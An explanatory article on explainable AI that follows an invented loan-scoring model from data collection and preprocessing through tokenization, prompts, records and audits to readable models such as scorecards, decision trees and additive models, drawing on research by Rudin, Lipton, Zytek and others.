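# Explaining an AI model from input to output: how data enters, which components interact and how factors are weighted

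## What does an explanation from input to output have to cover?

AI models turn data into outputs. A credit model turns a few facts about a person into a score, and a large language model turns a stretch of text into more text. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain to people how a model got from its input to its output. Such an explanation covers the input, meaning what data the model received and in what form; the processing, meaning how the model's components worked together on that data; and the output, including how much each factor counted towards it. A factor here is anything a person can name that an output may depend on, such as income or a passage in a document.

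How hard it is to explain a model from input to output depends on the model. Some models are one-line formulas that anyone who can do arithmetic can read. In a large language model, a single answer may depend on billions of numbers, and researchers have to reconstruct the processing by experiment. Few people have seen a complete explanation of a model's output, so it helps to begin with a model small enough to explain completely.

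### A loan decision, explained completely

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this invented model:

Score = 40 + 10 × income − 5 × debts − 4 × income × missed payment

Income is in thousands of euros a month, debts is the number of debts the applicant has, and missed payment is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise. The lender approves applicants who score at least 50. One applicant earns 3,000 euros a month, has two debts and has missed a payment. The lender refuses her, and the full explanation is as follows.

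The model received only three numbers about her: 3 for income, 2 for debts and 1 for the missed payment. It did not receive her age, her address or the size of the loan. Every applicant starts with 40 points. Her income adds 30 (10 × 3) and her debts subtract 10 (5 × 2). The missed payment subtracts another 12, because the formula multiplies it by income (4 × 3 × 1), so a missed payment lowers the score more for applicants with higher incomes. Her total was 48, two points short of 50, so the lender refused. With one debt instead of two she would have scored 53, and without the missed payment 60. With everything else unchanged, an income of about 3,334 euros would have been enough.

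The last term of the formula is an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Interactions cause many of the difficulties in this field, and they matter for the difference between local and global explanations. A local explanation concerns one output, such as her score of 48, while a global one concerns the model's behaviour in general. "Each debt lowers the score by five points" is a global statement that holds for every applicant. The effect of income, however, depends on payment history. An extra thousand euros a month adds 10 points for an applicant with a clean record but only 6 for one with a missed payment, so "income adds ten points per thousand euros" is wrong for the woman who was just turned down.

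An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually did, whether or not it sounds plausible. If the letter the lender has to write her said "Your income is too low for the loan you asked for", she would probably believe it, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the model never received the size of the loan. Checking this takes a minute with a one-line formula but requires experiments with a neural network.

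### Two meanings of "weight"

People who ask how a model weighs its inputs may mean either of two numbers. One is a parameter, which training sets and which then stays the same for every case. Engineers often call parameters weights. In the loan model, the parameters are 40, 10, −5 and −4. The other is a contribution, the amount that some method assigns to one factor in one output. This is closer to what most people outside the field mean by weight.

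The parameter for debts is −5 for every applicant, but the contribution is −10 for an applicant with two debts, −25 for one with five, and 0 for one with none. A customer with two debts who asks how much they counted against her needs the contribution, −10, while an auditor checking whether the model is harsh on debtors needs the parameter, −5.

The contribution of income depends on whether the missed payment is cleared first. Setting only the refused applicant's income to zero lowers her score from 48 to 30, so income seems to have contributed 18 points. Clearing the missed payment first raises her score to 60, and setting income to zero then lowers it to 30, so income seems to have contributed 30 points. Both calculations are correct. The 12 points of the last term belong to income and the missed payment jointly, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide them. Attribution methods,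 which divide an output or a change in it among factors, differ in how they make that choice. They also need a reference input, a case to compare with the one being explained. The comparison above used an applicant with no income, which is not very realistic for a bank customer.

Even with complete access to a model, explaining how factors are weighted requires a decision that the other two parts of the explanation don't. A person can read the model's parameters, but working out how much each factor contributed depends on assumptions that should be stated.

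### Where the three parts come from

The division into input, processing and output is much older than explainable AI. Systems analysts, who work out what business software has to do before anyone writes it, have described programs this way for decades. IBM's *Preparing Method of Operation Diagrams* (1971) explained how to draw HIPO (Hierarchy plus Input-Process-Output) diagrams and recommended them partly as a graphic language that everyone in the company could share.

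A few years later, IBM's *Improved Programming Technologies* (1974) illustrated the method with a payroll program. The diagram for gross pay has three boxes. The input box lists the payroll job record, the payroll master file and a table of pay rates. The process box lists three steps: add up the hours, find the right rate for the type of work, and calculate the pay. The output box lists an updated master file, a file of gross pay and, if something is wrong, an error message. Each step then has its own, more detailed diagram. The one for finding the rate shows the program checking the employee number, the type of work and any special conditions, such as overtime or holiday pay, before looking up the rate. It also has room for the name of the program routine that does this. These levels of detail are the "hierarchy" in the method's name, and anyone explaining an AI model also has to choose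 how many steps to break down further.

Official definitions still use this scheme. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose wording many AI laws and standards have adopted, describes an AI system as receiving input from its environment and processing it through one or more models to compute an output.

Explaining an AI model differs from explaining the payroll program in two ways. First, the middle box of a trained neural network has to be filled in afterward, because training sets the parameters and no designer had the box's contents in mind. IBM wanted programmers to draw the diagrams before they wrote any code, while the design was still clear in their heads. It complained that descriptions written at the end were often incomplete, because it is difficult to work back from what a program does with its bits to what it is for. Second, the payroll diagram lists the inputs without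 showing how much each one mattered. Nobody needs that information for a payroll, but it may be the first thing people want to know about a credit score.

### Three frameworks for dividing an explanation

Researchers have since proposed more exact lists of what an explanation should contain. One of the most usable is in *AI in Financial Services* (Ostmann and Dorobantu, 2021), written for the Alan Turing Institute at the request of the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator. The list has three questions about a system's logic: which input variables it relies on, how it transforms inputs into outputs, and under what conditions it would produce a given output. The example given is even smaller than the loan model: a credit score Y = 200 + 0.5X, where X is weekly income in pounds. It has one input, which it halves before adding 200, and a score of 600 requires a weekly income of £800.

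All three questions also have answers for the loan model, though longer ones. The first answer is the list of three inputs, the second is the formula, and the third takes a little algebra. An applicant with no missed payment needs an income of at least 1,000 euros plus 500 for each debt to be approved. After a missed payment, the requirement rises to roughly 1,667 euros plus 833 for each debt. A customer would probably find those two sentences more useful than the formula, and Ostmann and Dorobantu observe that customers are often interested in the third question.

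Ostmann and Dorobantu expect the first question to stay answerable for most complex models, but the second and third become hard to answer from the formula. Analysts then use explainability methods, many of which change the inputs and record what happens to the output. Ostmann and Dorobantu consider these methods reliable on the third question but often uncertain or incomplete on the second. That seems right. To learn whether one debt fewer would have changed the result, an analyst only has to run the model again with one debt fewer, and the answer is certain for that case. Working out the rule behind the answers from a limited number of runs is less certain. None of the three questions is directly about how much a factor contributed to one person's score. Ostmann and Dorobantu mention relative importance only later, as something that explainability methods can estimate.

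The second question, about transformation, gets a fuller treatment from a group of computer scientists based mostly in Italy. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, proposed to treat any model as a chain of transformation steps, and Rizzo (2025) develops the idea at greater length. In symbols the model is

f = f_N ∘ … ∘ f_2 ∘ f_1

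where f_1 acts on the input, f_2 acts on the result of f_1, and so on to the output. In a neural network a step may be a layer. The loan model has two steps: the first multiplies income by missed payment, and the second multiplies everything by its parameter and adds up. At each step many functions would have been possible, and training settles on one.

Different chains can lead to the same output. Rizzo and co-authors give the example of a model that tells pictures of zebras from pictures of salmon. It may have learned stripes and gills, or savannas and rivers, and its answers could look the same either way. Similarly, if the last term of the loan model were a flat penalty of 12 points for a missed payment, the refused applicant would still score exactly 48, so her score alone isn't enough to tell the two versions apart. But an applicant with an income of 2,000 euros, no debts and a missed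 payment would score 52 on the original and 48 on the altered version, so the lender would approve the loan only under the original.

From here the group defines an explanation as evidence plus an interpretation. Evidence is objective information extracted from the model, such as its parameters. An interpretation gives the evidence a meaning, so it is a hypothesis that can be tested and can turn out false. In their notation, a local explanation is E = g(e, x, ŷ, M), where the interpretation g takes the evidence e, one input x, its output ŷ and the model M. A global explanation is E = g(e, M), which leaves out the particular input and output. Faithfulness then depends heavily on the interpretation. For example, the number 10 in the loan formula is good evidence, but "Income earned her ten points per thousand euros" is a bad interpretation of it.

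Rizzo and co-authors' main cautionary example involves another use of the word "weight". Many neural networks compute attention weights afresh for each input. These numbers set how strongly the network draws on each piece of the input at a certain step. Researchers commonly took a large attention weight to mean that the piece was important for the output. Rizzo and co-authors call that interpretation plausible but report that later research disproved it, which leaves the value of attention for explanation unclear. They also suggest a score for the faithfulness of a whole explanation, Φ = Σ ε_i φ_i. It multiplies how faithful the interpretation is at each step (φ_i) by how far the evidence bears on that step (ε_i), then adds up the results. The field has no agreed way of measuring φ, so for now the formula is mostly useful for identifying what researchers would need to measure.

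Both frameworks also consider the person at the receiving end. Ostmann and Dorobantu note that customers may want plain language where senior managers are comfortable with technical terms, and Rizzo and co-authors require an explanation to answer a "why" question from its user. The General Framework for Generating Explanations, which appeared as a preprint in October 2026, sets out step by step how findings about a model become an account for a particular recipient. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, starts from a question, an audience and a context, and sorts the work of explaining into five roles. The loan case fits them like this:

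| Role | What it supplies | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Data interpretation | What the inputs mean and which of them can change | Income is monthly, in thousands of euros; the applicant can pay off a debt but can't undo a missed payment |
| Model interpretation | Rules or parameters read directly from the model | The formula |
| Output interpretation | Outputs the model really produced | 48, and 53 when someone runs it again with one debt |
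| Post-hoc analysis (optional) | Results of an extra analysis | A division of the joint 12 points between income and the missed payment |
| Aggregation | A selection of the findings, put into words for an audience | A short letter for her, the full formula for an auditor |

The roles attach to operations, so one method may use several of them, and some more than once. Reading a parameter is model interpretation, and computing a contribution is post-hoc analysis, even when the computation uses the model's internals as a shortcut. This keeps the two meanings of "weight" apart. A rule such as "refuse if there is a missed payment and income is under 3,000" can fall under either role, though it looks the same on paper in both cases. If the model itself applies the rule, reading it is model interpretation. If an analyst obtained the rule by fitting a simpler model to imitate the original model,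 it is post-hoc analysis and may be wrong about the original.

Zhong also wants every claim in an explanation to carry a record of its source, the operation that produced it, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations. The last role, aggregation, may only select and word claims already on record. This matters when a language model writes the explanation, because any new reason it adds needs its own evidence before it can go in the letter.

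An explanation can fill all five of the framework's roles and still be badly wrong. As Zhong writes, "Structural fit does not establish correctness, fidelity, understanding, or usefulness." The evidence for the framework is also thin so far. One author sorted published methods into the roles, compared the results with two earlier frameworks on three hand-picked cases, and ran no user study. It is not yet known whether other people would sort the methods the same way, and Zhong names that as the next thing to test. The framework looks most useful as a checklist for finding what an explanation has left out.

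### The model, the system and the decision

The explanation so far covers only the model, which is the learned function from input to output. The applicant dealt with a lender, whose system includes the model and the software, data sources, filters and people around it. In the loan case, the model's part ends with the number 48. The database that reported the missed payment, the cut-off of 50 and any employee who may overrule the result are parts of the system outside the model.

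AI models are hard to separate from AI systems in practice. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched the academic literature and more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models, with many ambiguities about the boundary between the two. For neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that the system consists of the model and further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

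Courts and regulators have already faced this question. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because components added at the system level had drawn out the behaviour, so an explanation of the model alone would have missed the cause. In another dispute, the facial recognition company Clearview AI argued that its algorithm was separate from its database of numerical codes for faces, which would make the algorithm a neutral tool. Where the line is drawn between a model and the rest of its system can determine who has to explain what, and laws also list what an organisation must disclose.

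The refused applicant's outcome depended on the lender's cut-off as well as the model's output. If the cut-off had been 45, she would have got the loan with the same three inputs, the same formula and the same score of 48. Even a faithful account of the model can't explain why the cut-off is 50. To find that out, she needs what Ostmann and Dorobantu call process information, which covers how people designed, developed and deployed the system. They also point out a mistake that people can make after the model has produced a score. An employee who sees a score of 48 and a missed payment on file may count the missed payment against her again, not knowing that it has already lowered her score by 12 points.

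Explaining an output can also be confused with explaining the world. In *A general framework for scientifically inspired explanations in AI*, Tuckey, Russo and Broda (2020) consider a user who asks of a picture, "Why is this a cat?" Between two people, that question is about the animal. When the user asks an AI system, they argue, the explanation has to address why the system classified the picture as a cat, which may have little to do with what makes something a cat. Similarly, the formula explains the 48 but doesn't show that the applicant would have failed to repay, which the lender would need evidence from past loans to support. The formula also doesn't justify counting the same missed payment more heavily against a higher earner, and the lender would have to give its own reasons for doing so.

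## How does data reach the model, and what happens to it on the way?

The lender's software had to turn records about the refused applicant into the three numbers the loan model received, a step engineers call preprocessing. She had entered a yearly salary of 36,000 euros on a form, a credit agency's file listed two debts, and her payment history showed one instalment paid 31 days late.

| What the lender collected | What the software did | What the model received |
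|---|---|---|
| A yearly salary of 36,000 euros | Divided it by 12, then by 1,000 | Income: 3 |
| Two debts in a credit agency's file | Counted them | Debts: 2 |
| A payment 31 days late | Checked whether any payment was more than 30 days late | Missed payment: 1 |

The lender rejected her application because of the 30-day rule. Under a 60-day rule, the same late payment would be recorded as a 0, her score would be 60 instead of 48, and the lender would approve the loan with the same formula, parameters and cut-off of 50. An explanation that begins with "you missed a payment" therefore omits an earlier step, the lender's rule for what counts as missed, and presents the result of that rule as a fact about her.

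### From a form to a row of numbers

Data collection comes first, and every later step depends on it. If the credit agency hasn't yet recorded that she paid off a debt last week, the model receives a 2 instead of the correct value, 1, which would have given her 53 points and the loan.

During cleaning, software removes duplicates, converts units and drops unneeded columns, but it can also damage good data. In much of Europe, a dot separates the thousands, so a program that reads "36.000" as thirty-six turns her salary into 36 euros a year. The model would then receive an income of 0.003 and calculate a score of about 30, even though the formula is correct.

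In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) prepared an extract from the 1994 US census this way for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Patel dropped two columns, one with a statistical figure for how many people each row represents and one that repeated the person's education as a number. Where a value was missing, Patel kept the row and entered "Missing" as a separate category. Many organisations instead fill such gaps with a typical value, which statisticians call imputation. If the credit agency had sent nothing about the loan applicant and the software had filled the gap with 1, she would have got the loan based on a debt count that nobody had observed.

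Most models accept only numbers, so categories such as occupation need encoding. One-hot encoding gives every possible value its own column and puts a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Patel's table had 12 human-readable columns, and after encoding the model received 106, including 15 for occupation.

Scaling brings numbers of different sizes into a similar range. A common version subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread: z = (x − μ) / σ. With an average income of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the applicant's 3 would become 1, which is no longer recognisable as a salary.

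Engineers also add derived features, such as "missed payment", which they calculate from other data. This step can lose information. For example, a payment 31 days late and one 300 days late both become a 1, so nobody can tell from the 1 how late the payment was.

### Raw data or engineered features?

The lender can explain its decision in terms of the data it collected or the data the model received. The choice matters because, as Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) concluded in *The Need for Interpretable Features* after building models for people in five fields, a model is only as interpretable as its features. In one project, social workers used a model to help decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The model was a linear regression, one of the easiest kinds to read, with more than 400 inputs that people had designed by hand and named in ordinary English. The social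 workers were still confused, mostly by the inputs. One was "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another recorded that both parents' dates of birth were missing. This lowered the predicted risk, and a social worker couldn't imagine why missing dates would protect a child.

Users in different fields wanted different things. Surgeons who received an average heart rate found the original signal more useful. Security analysts preferred the raw network logs to summary figures, because they had to look up the suspicious web domains anyway. Satellite operators asked the developers to mark imputed values, which they couldn't tell from real measurements. Zytek and colleagues conclude that developers should also build transformations that turn the model's input back into something its users can recognise, by undoing the scaling, merging one-hot columns into a single category and flagging imputed values.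 They base this on their own projects and don't claim that their list of useful properties is complete.

In *Pyreal*, Zytek, Wang and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into software. Their example is a model of Californian house prices. In a standard explanation, an estate agent sees how much a median income of 1.23, a latitude and a longitude contributed. Pyreal shows the income as $34,231 and the coordinates as the town of San Bruno. Its developers report that in their own studies it produced more useful explanations than existing tools.

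Translating the model's input back into everyday terms can also mislead. In the loan case, if the letter says "Your payment was 31 days late, which lowered your score by 12 points," the applicant may think that 40 days would have lowered it more. It wouldn't have, because the model receives the same 1 for any payment more than 30 days late. A letter that says "You missed a payment" leaves out that she did pay, and that paying one day earlier would have got her the loan. The best letter would give both the 31 days and the 30-day rule.

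The form of the data can also change how important a factor appears to be. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using SHAP, a widely used attribution method. Without changing the trained model, they replaced exact ages with age groups before computing the explanation. For one person in their census data, age fell from the most important factor to the fifth most important. Merging racial categories could bring the importance of race close to zero. A lender worried about a discrimination claim could search for a grouping that makes age seem unimportant, and this would look like ordinary data preparation.

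Patel repeated the experiment on 120 people. SHAP relies on random sampling, so its results vary slightly between runs, and Patel first measured this variation, which Hwang and colleagues had not done. In all six versions tested, grouping ages changed the contribution of age by more than the variation between runs. Depending on the version, the contribution of age changed greatly for between 45% and 94% of people while their predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features hardly changed, though, whereas Hwang and colleagues found that age often fell three to five places where it had ranked first. The two studies used different models and data, and Patel tested only one model and grouped only one feature, so it is unclear how often grouping changes the ranking.

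Patel also proved that, for the version of SHAP in the study, grouping the ages gives exactly the same explanation as leaving the model unchanged and giving it a person whose age has already been rounded. If f is the model, q the grouping and x the person, the explanation concerns f(q(x)), while the decision came from f(x), so the explanation is about a slightly different applicant. An auditor can guard against that by insisting that the explained input is the one the model received when it made the decision.

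### From text to tokens, numbers and vectors

A language model receives text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens before the model runs. The tokenizer for GPT-4, for example, breaks long numbers into groups of up to three digits from the left, so a salary typed as 36000 becomes "360" and "00". If the salary is typed with a comma, as 36,000, it becomes "36", the comma and "000". The model therefore receives different tokens for the same salary.

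An algorithm builds the vocabulary, the fixed list of possible tokens, from a large collection of text. The most common algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and keeps merging the most frequent neighbouring pair until the list is full. Frequent words end up as one token, while rare ones are split into several. Every developer uses different text and settings, so their models split words differently. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), the word "antidisestablishmentarianism" takes nine tokens in Claude and five in Gemini or Grok.

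Each token has a number, which is only its place in the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a row in its embedding table. The row is a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, often thousands of them. The word "dogs" has its own vector if it is a single token, but if the tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model has to combine two vectors to represent the plural.

The table gives a token the same vector wherever it appears in the text, so "the bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" would produce the same set of vectors. The model therefore also needs information about position. Some models add a separate vector for each position. Many recent ones rotate certain vectors by an angle that depends on position when comparing tokens with each other.

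After these steps the model has no direct access to spelling, because a token's number does not indicate which letters the token contains. The model can only learn this indirectly from its training text. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes an attempt to restore this information by adding spelling to the token vectors. In one informal question about how often the letter R occurs in "strawberry", the ordinary model answered 2 and the altered one answered 3. On a proper test of writing words backwards, both models scored 0%, so the letters alone were evidently not enough for that task.

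*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models counted letters less accurately when a word was split into more tokens. Such words also tend to be longer and rarer, so the splitting may not be the only reason.

Some differences that a person can't see still reach the model. A Latin "a" and a Cyrillic "a" look identical on a screen but have different character codes, so swapping one for the other can change the tokens. An explanation that highlights words on the screen can leave this difference invisible.

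### How much does the tokenizer matter?

The tokenizer's effect is hard to measure by comparing finished products, because they also differ in size, architecture and training data. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters each, keeping the architecture, starting values and mix of training data the same and changing only the tokenizer. They then asked the models simple multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Native speakers had written altered versions of each question, with changes such as typing errors, missing accents and unusual characters.

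They measure the share of its original accuracy that a model loses when the question changes. A fall from 80% correct to 60% is a loss of 0.25. The models lost 0.24 on average, ranging from 0.17 for the best tokenizer to 0.27 for the worst. Typing errors and similar noise caused larger losses in the other languages (0.21) than in English (0.15). Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" ("day count"). If the space is misplaced by one letter, Llama 3.2's tokenizer produces "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı", which bear little resemblance to the two original words.

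The largest loss, 0.53 on average, came from decorative characters such as letters in circles. The loss was only 0.11 for one model, XGLM, because its tokenizer first converts them to plain letters. This conversion also removes any sign that the input contained decorative characters, and it leaves the model unable to write them.

Increasing the model's size helped little, with versions of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters losing 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of tokenizer affects behaviour, but it can't show which property is responsible, because the 14 tokenizers differ in vocabulary size, algorithm and several other ways at once. All models also read the same number of tokens, which meant very different amounts of text, but the differences in robustness remained when Altıntaş and colleagues trained four models on equal amounts of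 text.

A larger comparison is harder to interpret. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers 54 tokenizers and finds that the choice affects every language, most of all those with little training data. It measures performance in bits per byte, the amount of information a model needs to encode each byte of text, where lower is better. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, show that this measure favours some tokenizers before a model has learned anything:

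bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token

An untrained model that considers all V tokens equally likely needs log₂ V bits for each. With a larger vocabulary, the text splits into fewer tokens but the model needs more bits for each, and the two effects don't cancel out. The untrained model scores best with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 504 on Hindi and about 117,000 on Russian. Some of the differences between languages in the 54-tokenizer study may therefore come from the measure. The *TokSuite* results are less prone to this problem because *TokSuite* counts correct answers.

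### What else is in the prompt

When someone sends a chatbot a message, the model usually receives much more than that message. Software joins several texts into one sequence of tokens, called the context. It typically starts with a system prompt, which contains instructions from the company running the product. The conversation so far comes next, together with any documents retrieved by a search and any results from tools such as a database. Special marker tokens separate the parts. The software normally supplies the earlier messages again for every reply, because the model's parameters don't change during a conversation and so can't store it. If the context becomes too long for the model, the software has to shorten or drop part of it, and users may not notice.

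Suppose the lender uses a language model to write its letters. The system prompt specifies a polite tone, a tool supplies the score of 48, and a search step retrieves the page of the lender's policy with the cut-off. If the search retrieves an old page with a cut-off of 45, the letter will wrongly state that the applicant qualifies. The error comes from the search step, since the language model used its input correctly.

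A model's outputs also become its inputs. Even within one answer, each token the model writes joins the context for the next. An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly to complete a task. The model writes a request, such as one for the applicant's payment history. The program carries it out, adds the request and the result to the context, and runs the model again. If the model wrongly summarizes the history as "no late payments" and the program later drops the original record to save space, every later step relies on the wrong summary. An analyst who explains only the last output could describe it faithfully and still miss the mistake.

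Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the embedding table is part of the model because training sets its numbers, while the system prompt, the search step, the tools, the program that runs an agent and the lender's 30-day rule are parts of the system. The tokenizer is a borderline case. It is ordinary software that runs before the neural network, but the model is useless with a different one because the token numbers would point to the wrong rows of the table. In practice, it helps to ask who can change each part. An employee can change the 30-day rule or a system prompt in minutes without changing the model's parameters.

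### Records that make the path traceable

An explanation of a disputed decision can use only the information that someone has kept. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) argues that a system is transparent to a person to the extent that it can answer that person's legitimate questions. Its ability to answer depends on which information exists in the system, how each step transforms it and who has access to it. If the lender stores the 1 and deletes the 31 days, no explanation method can later show the applicant how close she was to the limit.

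Data lineage is a record of where each value came from and which steps changed it. For the missed payment, it would trace the 1 back to the rule, the 31 days and the database that supplied them. Zytek and colleagues distinguish features that people can trace to their source from features they could also recalculate. "Test grade over time" clearly comes from test grades, but people couldn't recalculate it from the name alone because it might be a trend or a difference from the average. Lineage can show that the lender applied a 30-day rule but not why it chose 30, and the source it leads back to may itself be wrong.

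Documentation can supply some of the data's meaning. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to record what unusual or heavily processed data is supposed to represent. If a credit system uses GPS locations, the records must state what the locations indicate about a person. The ICO also expects a record of every update to the model and its effect on outputs. Developers also write datasheets, which describe what a dataset contains, how it was collected and what it is suitable for. A datasheet describes the dataset as a whole, so it won't show that one applicant's file was out of date. If it covers only the training data, it also omits any data the model has received since.

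For a language model, the record should include the full prompt exactly as the model received it, the model version and the settings. A transcript of the visible chat isn't enough, because it lacks the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the tool results. For an agent, the log has to cover every run of the model in order. Even a complete log doesn't contain the documents that the search step didn't select, or show how much the model relied on those it received. Full prompts also tend to contain personal data, which gives organisations a reason to delete them.

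The records may also belong to different organisations. A company that rents a language model may not see the text that the provider adds to the prompt, while the provider knows little about the company's database. Brännström and colleagues examined this division in a Swedish-led assessment of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. They point out that a question such as "Why was the candidate rejected?" concerns the whole process, so the provider's or the employer's documents alone may not be enough to answer it.

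### How often audits cover each stage

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews the literature on AI audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of a system fit together. The researchers screened 4,259 documents and found 58 of this kind. One example they give is an audit that checks whether sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that affect its output. The misread dot in "36.000" is the same kind of error.

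| Stage | Share of the 58 documents that cover it |
|---|---|
| Data and input | 87.9% |
| Wider social and organisational setting | 77.6% |
| Model | 67.2% |
| Output | 65.5% |
| Deployment | 51.7% |
| User interaction | 48.3% |

The selection of documents favours data, because Davis and colleagues left out audits that look only at a model. They cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which over 57% of measures for responsible AI addressed the model and only 3% the full system. About two-thirds of the 58 documents also propose an audit without carrying one out, so the 87.9% figure for data mostly reflects what auditors think they should examine. Only 8.6% of the documents assess completeness, which includes whether the data entering a model has everything the model needs. Generative, general-purpose and multimodal systems together account for 29.3% of the documents, and the searches date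 from November 2024. The review therefore offers little evidence on how often anyone checks the assembled prompt of a language model or the steps of an agent.

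## When can a model's processing simply be read?

Good records show which numbers a model received. For some kinds of model, a person can then see what happens to those numbers by reading the model itself, without running experiments. Most of these models work on tabular data, where each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a feature.

### Linear models and scorecards

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a parameter and adds up the results:

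score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each term is a component, and the components combine only by addition. Two features interact only if someone adds their product as an extra term, as in the loan model. The two terms that contain income in that model add up to income × (10 − 4 × missed payment), so the effect of income depends on missed payment and can't be given as a single number.

A scorecard is a linear model with whole-number points that people can add up on paper. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin prints one that a learning algorithm produced to predict whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. In the scorecard shown by Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, for example, and being 40 or older takes one off. There are five such items, and a table converts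 the total into a risk: 26.9% for 0 points, 50% for 1, 73.1% for 2, 88.1% for 3 and 95.3% for 4. These figures follow a logistic curve:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − points))

Going from 0 points to 1 raises the risk by 23 percentage points, but going from 3 to 4 raises it by only 7. The items don't interact in the score, yet each item's effect on the risk depends on all the others. Anyone explaining a scorecard has to make clear whether they mean the points or the risk.

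### Decision trees and rule lists

A decision tree is made of questions, and each answer leads either to another question or to an output. For any one case, only the questions along a single path matter. Factors interact because each question applies only to the cases that reach it, and the earlier answers determine which cases those are.

The lender's decision can be written as a tree that checks for a missed payment, then the number of debts, then income. The refused applicant had missed a payment and had two debts, so she needed an income of at least 3,334 euros, which she didn't have. Without the missed payment, the threshold would have been 2,000 euros. The tree is easier to follow than the formula but much bigger. For applicants with up to five debts, it needs 12 questions about income and has 24 end points, while the formula has four parameters. The tree also leaves out the score,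 so she couldn't see from the tree that she was only two points short.

In a rule list, the first rule that fits a case decides the output. Rudin gives a complete example for predicting arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
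4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Age and prior offences interact here: two prior offences lead to a prediction of arrest at 22 but not at 30. The list looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm found it by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, though Rudin reports that this one took under a minute.

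### Additive models

A generalised additive model replaces each product in the linear formula with a curve, and it may also include functions of two features:

g(y) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here g is a fixed conversion, such as the one between a risk and points. Each f is a component that people can plot, and the components' values still add up. The loan model is a simple case in which the curves for income and debts are straight lines and the only pair function is −4 × income × missed payment. With curves that bend, a model could learn that the fifth debt matters more than the first. Interactions appear only in the pair functions. The best-known version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), builds its functions from many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the error left by the earlier ones.

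Koike (2026), in *BAM*, shows how to read such a model for one passenger on the Titanic. The score starts at −0.010. The component for sex and class adds 0.005, the one for age and class subtracts 2.012, and the one for sex and the number of siblings or spouses aboard adds 0.097. The total is about −1.92, which converts to a 13% chance of survival, and the passenger died. Almost all of the result comes from the component for age and class, which strongly lowers the score of adults in third class.

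### What does it mean for a model to be transparent?

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguishes three properties that people tend to lump together:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, parameter and calculation has a meaning that people can grasp.
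- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure. For a linear model, for instance, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution.

A model can be understandable in one sense but not in others. Zytek and colleagues' project used a linear regression that confused social workers. Its training was well understood, but nobody could work through more than 400 terms in their head, and the meaning of some inputs was unclear. A large decision tree may have hundreds of questions but only ten on each path, so a customer could check her own result even though an auditor couldn't take in the whole tree.

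Lipton therefore doesn't accept that linear models, rule lists or trees are readable by nature. A very large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes linear and rule-based models, in which the parts between input and output have a meaning, from most black boxes, in which only the inputs and outputs do. Terms also vary between papers. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean understanding how a model gets from an input to its output, a meaning that doesn't concern training.

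### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterward. She uses "black box" to mean a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

Rudin's main argument is against explaining a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and users can't tell which. Even close agreement doesn't show that the two models use the same factors. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica imitated it with a linear model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might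 not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern.

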